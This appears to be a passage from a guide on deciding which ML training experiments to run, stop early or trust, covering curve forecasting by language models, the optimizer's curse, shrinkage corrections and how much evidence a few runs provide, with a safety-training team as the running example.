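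*K2-V2* (2025) describes a language-model training run that automatically went back to an earlier checkpoint after wide spikes in the loss but not after narrow ones, which often correct themselves. For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises cancelling an expensive run before launch if the starting model already scores near 0% or 100%.

The safety-training team might write this rule: "After week two, give a saved copy of the model a short round of post-training and test it. Stop the run unless the copy's rate of unsafe answers is at least 1 point lower than the current recipe's was at the same stage."

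Under this rule, the team can mistakenly stop a winner or finish a loser. Here, a winner is a candidate that would cut unsafe answers by 3 points, and a loser is one that would change nothing. With run-to-run noise of 1 point per model, the rule stops 76% of losers. The share of winners it stops depends on how much of their effect is visible by week two. The table assumes that 30% of candidates are winners, that the testing takes no extra time, and that the team always has another equally promising candidate to start.

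| Rule | Winners stopped | Average weeks per run | Winners found per 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Stop at week two, full effect visible | 8% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Stop at week two, half the effect visible | 36% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Stop at week two, no effect visible yet | 76% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The same early-stopping rule can increase the number of winners found by more than half or cut it by nearly half. Before adopting it, the team should test checkpoints from past runs to see when the eventual winners pulled ahead. This needs no new training, and *What Broke & Why* recommends searching old checkpoints and logs before launching anything.

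Early rankings can mislead even when they are somewhat informative. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) lists training length among the factors that can reverse a comparison between optimizers. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of settings for one kind of post-training, several rankings kept fluctuating after they had become informative, so the researchers used early scores to decide which settings to train further instead of stopping them all at the same point.

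Running a loser for eight weeks is also an easier error to discover than stopping a winner, because nobody sees what the stopped run would have achieved. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an AI system that checked training runs every 15 minutes and stopped 62.1% of them early, which cut GPU use by an estimated 40–60%. This saving doesn't show whether the stopping rule is good, since stopping runs at random would also save time. To check its rule, a team should occasionally finish a pilot that the rule would have stopped. It should also keep the last checkpoint of every stopped run, so that it can resume the run if later results make the candidate look better.

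### Forecasting the rest of a run from its first fifth

A forecaster may be able to use more of the information in an early curve than a fixed threshold does. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. These forecasts come after a run has started, unlike those in the earlier section on predicting results.

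The researchers gave each forecast a *skill* score, where 0 means it was no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means it was perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, so its errors were typically about a third as large as those from repeating the last value. The best program that only extrapolated curves scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best extrapolation program scored 0.13. On runs that individual users had uploaded, often with few measurements, Opus 5 scored 0.31.

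Records of past runs helped more than extra effort. The researchers built a database of 1,726 past runs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar ones lowered its error on loss curves by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%, which could have been chance. Even with the large database, the error more than doubled on over a tenth of the questions. Letting models run code and search the literature cost at least twice as much and helped little.

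A team can also train its own forecaster. Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 918 logged runs in about 1.2 GPU-hours. It matched Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves, but it did no better than repeating the last value when forecasting reinforcement learning rewards. Rates of unsafe answers are probably closer to noisy rewards than to smooth losses, so the loss-curve result is unlikely to apply to a safety team's runs.

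Good forecasts don't always lead to good stopping decisions. In a replay of ten groups of pretraining runs, the researchers used forecasts made at the 20% mark to choose which runs to continue. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, they needed to continue only one run per group to get, on average, within 1% of the group's range of the best final loss. When they instead continued the runs that were already ahead, they had to keep a quarter or half of each group to do as well, so the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget on one set of groups and 42.6% on the other. The forecasts produced no such saving for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and across all the groups no forecaster was significantly better than choosing the current leader.

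On six of the pretraining groups, Claude Opus 5 predicted the curves slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did (0.80 against 0.75), yet the run it chose ended 19% of the range away from the best. A forecaster that is equally too optimistic about every run has lower skill but still ranks the runs correctly, whereas small errors in different directions can put the wrong run on top. A team choosing a forecaster to pick runs should therefore check how well it ranks them as well as how closely it predicts their curves.

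The forecasters did best when they were told about a change that hadn't happened yet. The researchers trained 72 small models and froze part of the model in half of them after the first fifth of training. When given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in the freezing. Without the description, they did no better than guessing. In a further experiment, where some changes helped and others hurt, they got 36 and 35 out of 36 right. The effects were large, so these results don't show that language models can rank subtle changes.

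Zhao and colleagues point out that one decision at 20% is only a small part of managing experiments. A researcher also decides when to check the runs, which to extend, which to restart with new settings, and how to use the time freed by stopping a run. Each decision changes which results are available for the next. Zhao and colleagues propose testing the whole process under a fixed budget and counting the promising runs that a forecaster stops by mistake.

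Postponing close decisions is one simple improvement. In the 72-run experiment, the researchers tried a rule that continued every run to the halfway point if the candidates on either side of the cut-off differed by less than the noise. When they combined this rule with choosing the runs that were currently ahead, they always kept the best run. This used 62.5% of the computing needed to finish every run, compared with 40% for deciding 20% of the way through.

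### Why chosen candidates disappoint

A team that picks the candidate with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed by the result, even if its estimates are right on average, because the top candidate is likely to be partly good and partly lucky. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. If three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

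The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With true values one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader's query led them to an error in their simulation. The decision maker in that example expects too much on average, despite picking the best option 73% of the time.

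For the safety-training team, suppose the true effects of the 16 candidates average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors in the pilot estimates also have a standard deviation of 4. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Half of their variance comes from real differences and half from error. The best estimate of a candidate's true effect is

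average + [*τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (estimate − average)

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *σ* that of the errors. Here the fraction is 16 ÷ (16 + 16) = ½, so the team should halve every estimate. The highest of 16 pilots will show a cut of about 10 points on average (1.77 × 5.7), and the candidate behind it will deliver about 5.

Halving all the estimates keeps their order but can change what the team does. A 5-point cut in a pilot appears to clear the 3-point threshold, but the corrected figure of 2.5 doesn't. Correction can also change the order if some estimates are more accurate than others. Suppose one candidate shows a 6-point cut with an error of 4, and another shows a 5-point cut with an error of 2. The corrected figures are 3 and 4, so the candidate with the lower raw score should go first.

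Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta, where the estimated effects of experiments selected for launch were often too high. The method uses past experiments to estimate how large effects usually are, then adjusts the correction for each new experiment accordingly. A team with few records has to guess *τ*, but a rough correction is better than none. Applying the full correction to forecasts that already allow for error would count the same uncertainty twice.

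Another remedy is to repeat the winner with a new random seed and use only the new result to estimate its effect. The new run had no part in the selection, so chance is as likely to lower its result as to raise it. Repeating the run doesn't help with errors that every pilot shares, such as an effect that disappears at full size.

With errors as large as in this example, a full run comes in at half of its pilot estimate on average, even when the choice to run it was sound. A result that low is not by itself a reason to blame the people who chose the run.

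### Keeping a record of what the team refused

To judge its choices, a team needs to know which experiments it turned down. On the day it decides, it should add the rank of each of the 16 candidates, the decision and a one-sentence reason to its record of forecasts. Later it should add what it did after each result. The team can still learn the result of an experiment it turned down, for example if another laboratory publishes the same one.

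Results from the chosen candidates alone make forecasts look less accurate than they are. If forecasts have an R² of 0.49 across all 16 candidates, the R² falls to about 0.17 among the three with the highest forecasts, because those forecasts are similar and most of the remaining difference in results is due to luck. A team that looked only at its full runs could conclude that its forecasters were nearly useless. It also couldn't discover that it keeps rejecting one kind of good idea.

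To find out what its ranking misses, a team has to occasionally fund candidates from lower down the list, including some it expects to fail. Research funders already use lotteries, but to settle near-ties. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), bodies such as the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have drawn lots among proposals above a minimum standard. Heyard (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposes a lottery for proposals whose ranking is too uncertain to place them above or below the cut-off.

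A full run of a randomly chosen refused candidate would take a third of the half-year, so a pilot is a better way to test one. The half-yearly pilot that checks the critics can also serve this purpose if the team draws the candidate from everything it refused. The draw has to be random, because otherwise people will pick the refused candidate they secretly like. If the team drew from eight candidates, the result represents all eight when the team calculates how accurate its forecasts were. Several surprising successes from the same kind of candidate would be a good reason to change the ranking, but a single one doesn't discredit it.

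### What three runs can prove

Suppose a good selection process finds a winner in 40% of full runs and a poor one in 20%. The two are about equally likely to produce exactly one winner in three runs (43% and 38%), and the good process produces none 22% of the time. If the team initially thought there was a 50% chance that its process was the poor one, three failures would raise that to only 70%. Three results are therefore too few to justify firing someone or giving them control of the cluster. Distinguishing the two processes reliably would take roughly 40 full runs, which is more than six years' work.

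A team can learn more from checking its forecasts than from counting successes and failures, because it can see how far off each forecast was, but it still needs many of them. If a team measures an R² of 0.49 over 20 forecasts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.76. With 60 forecasts, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.66. A team that does 12 short pilots and three full runs every six months needs two years to collect 60 forecasts, or six months if it pools its records with three similar teams.

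Pooled records should keep one-day pilots separate from two-month runs, because someone who predicts pilots well may predict long runs poorly. Because teams measure different things, they also need to divide each error by the typical spread of results in that setting before combining the errors. Several forecasts that rest on the same mistaken assumption provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a run similar to the new one, so records from a team doing related work are more useful than a large collection of unrelated ones. They also recommend taking measurements often during each run.

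### Signs of a failing process

A team can notice some faults, such as every result confirming the plan, long before it has enough results to measure its success rate. If forecasters gave each experiment a 60% chance of success, ten successes in a row should happen only 0.6% of the time. The team may be running experiments whose answers it already knows, or reading unclear results generously. It can check for generous readings by giving the raw results to someone who doesn't know which outcome the proposer wanted.

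It is also suspicious if a team never stops a run early. In the earlier example, if the full effect is visible by week two, the stopping rule should end 56% of runs, so the chance of six in a row all continuing is less than 1%. Either the thresholds are so loose that no run can fail them, or people are overriding them. Teams can log every override with its reason and the run's final result to check whether the exceptions were worth making.

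The most serious sign is that no result changes a decision. In the data-filter example, the team would adopt the filter without a run, but a run has a 56% chance of a negative result that would reverse that decision. A team that often picks experiments like this should change its plans about half the time. If it runs six without changing its plans, it is probably making its decisions before the results arrive, and could have used the year's hardware for something else.

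Safety tests on changes that a team already plans to ship are an exception. In the earlier example, where the team put the chance of danger at 0.5%, the test would raise an alarm only about 5% of the time. Ten such tests in a row would raise no alarm 58% of the time, even if the test worked as intended. The team should judge the process for these tests by whether they catch faults the team has planted, and whether anyone would really delay the release after an alarm.
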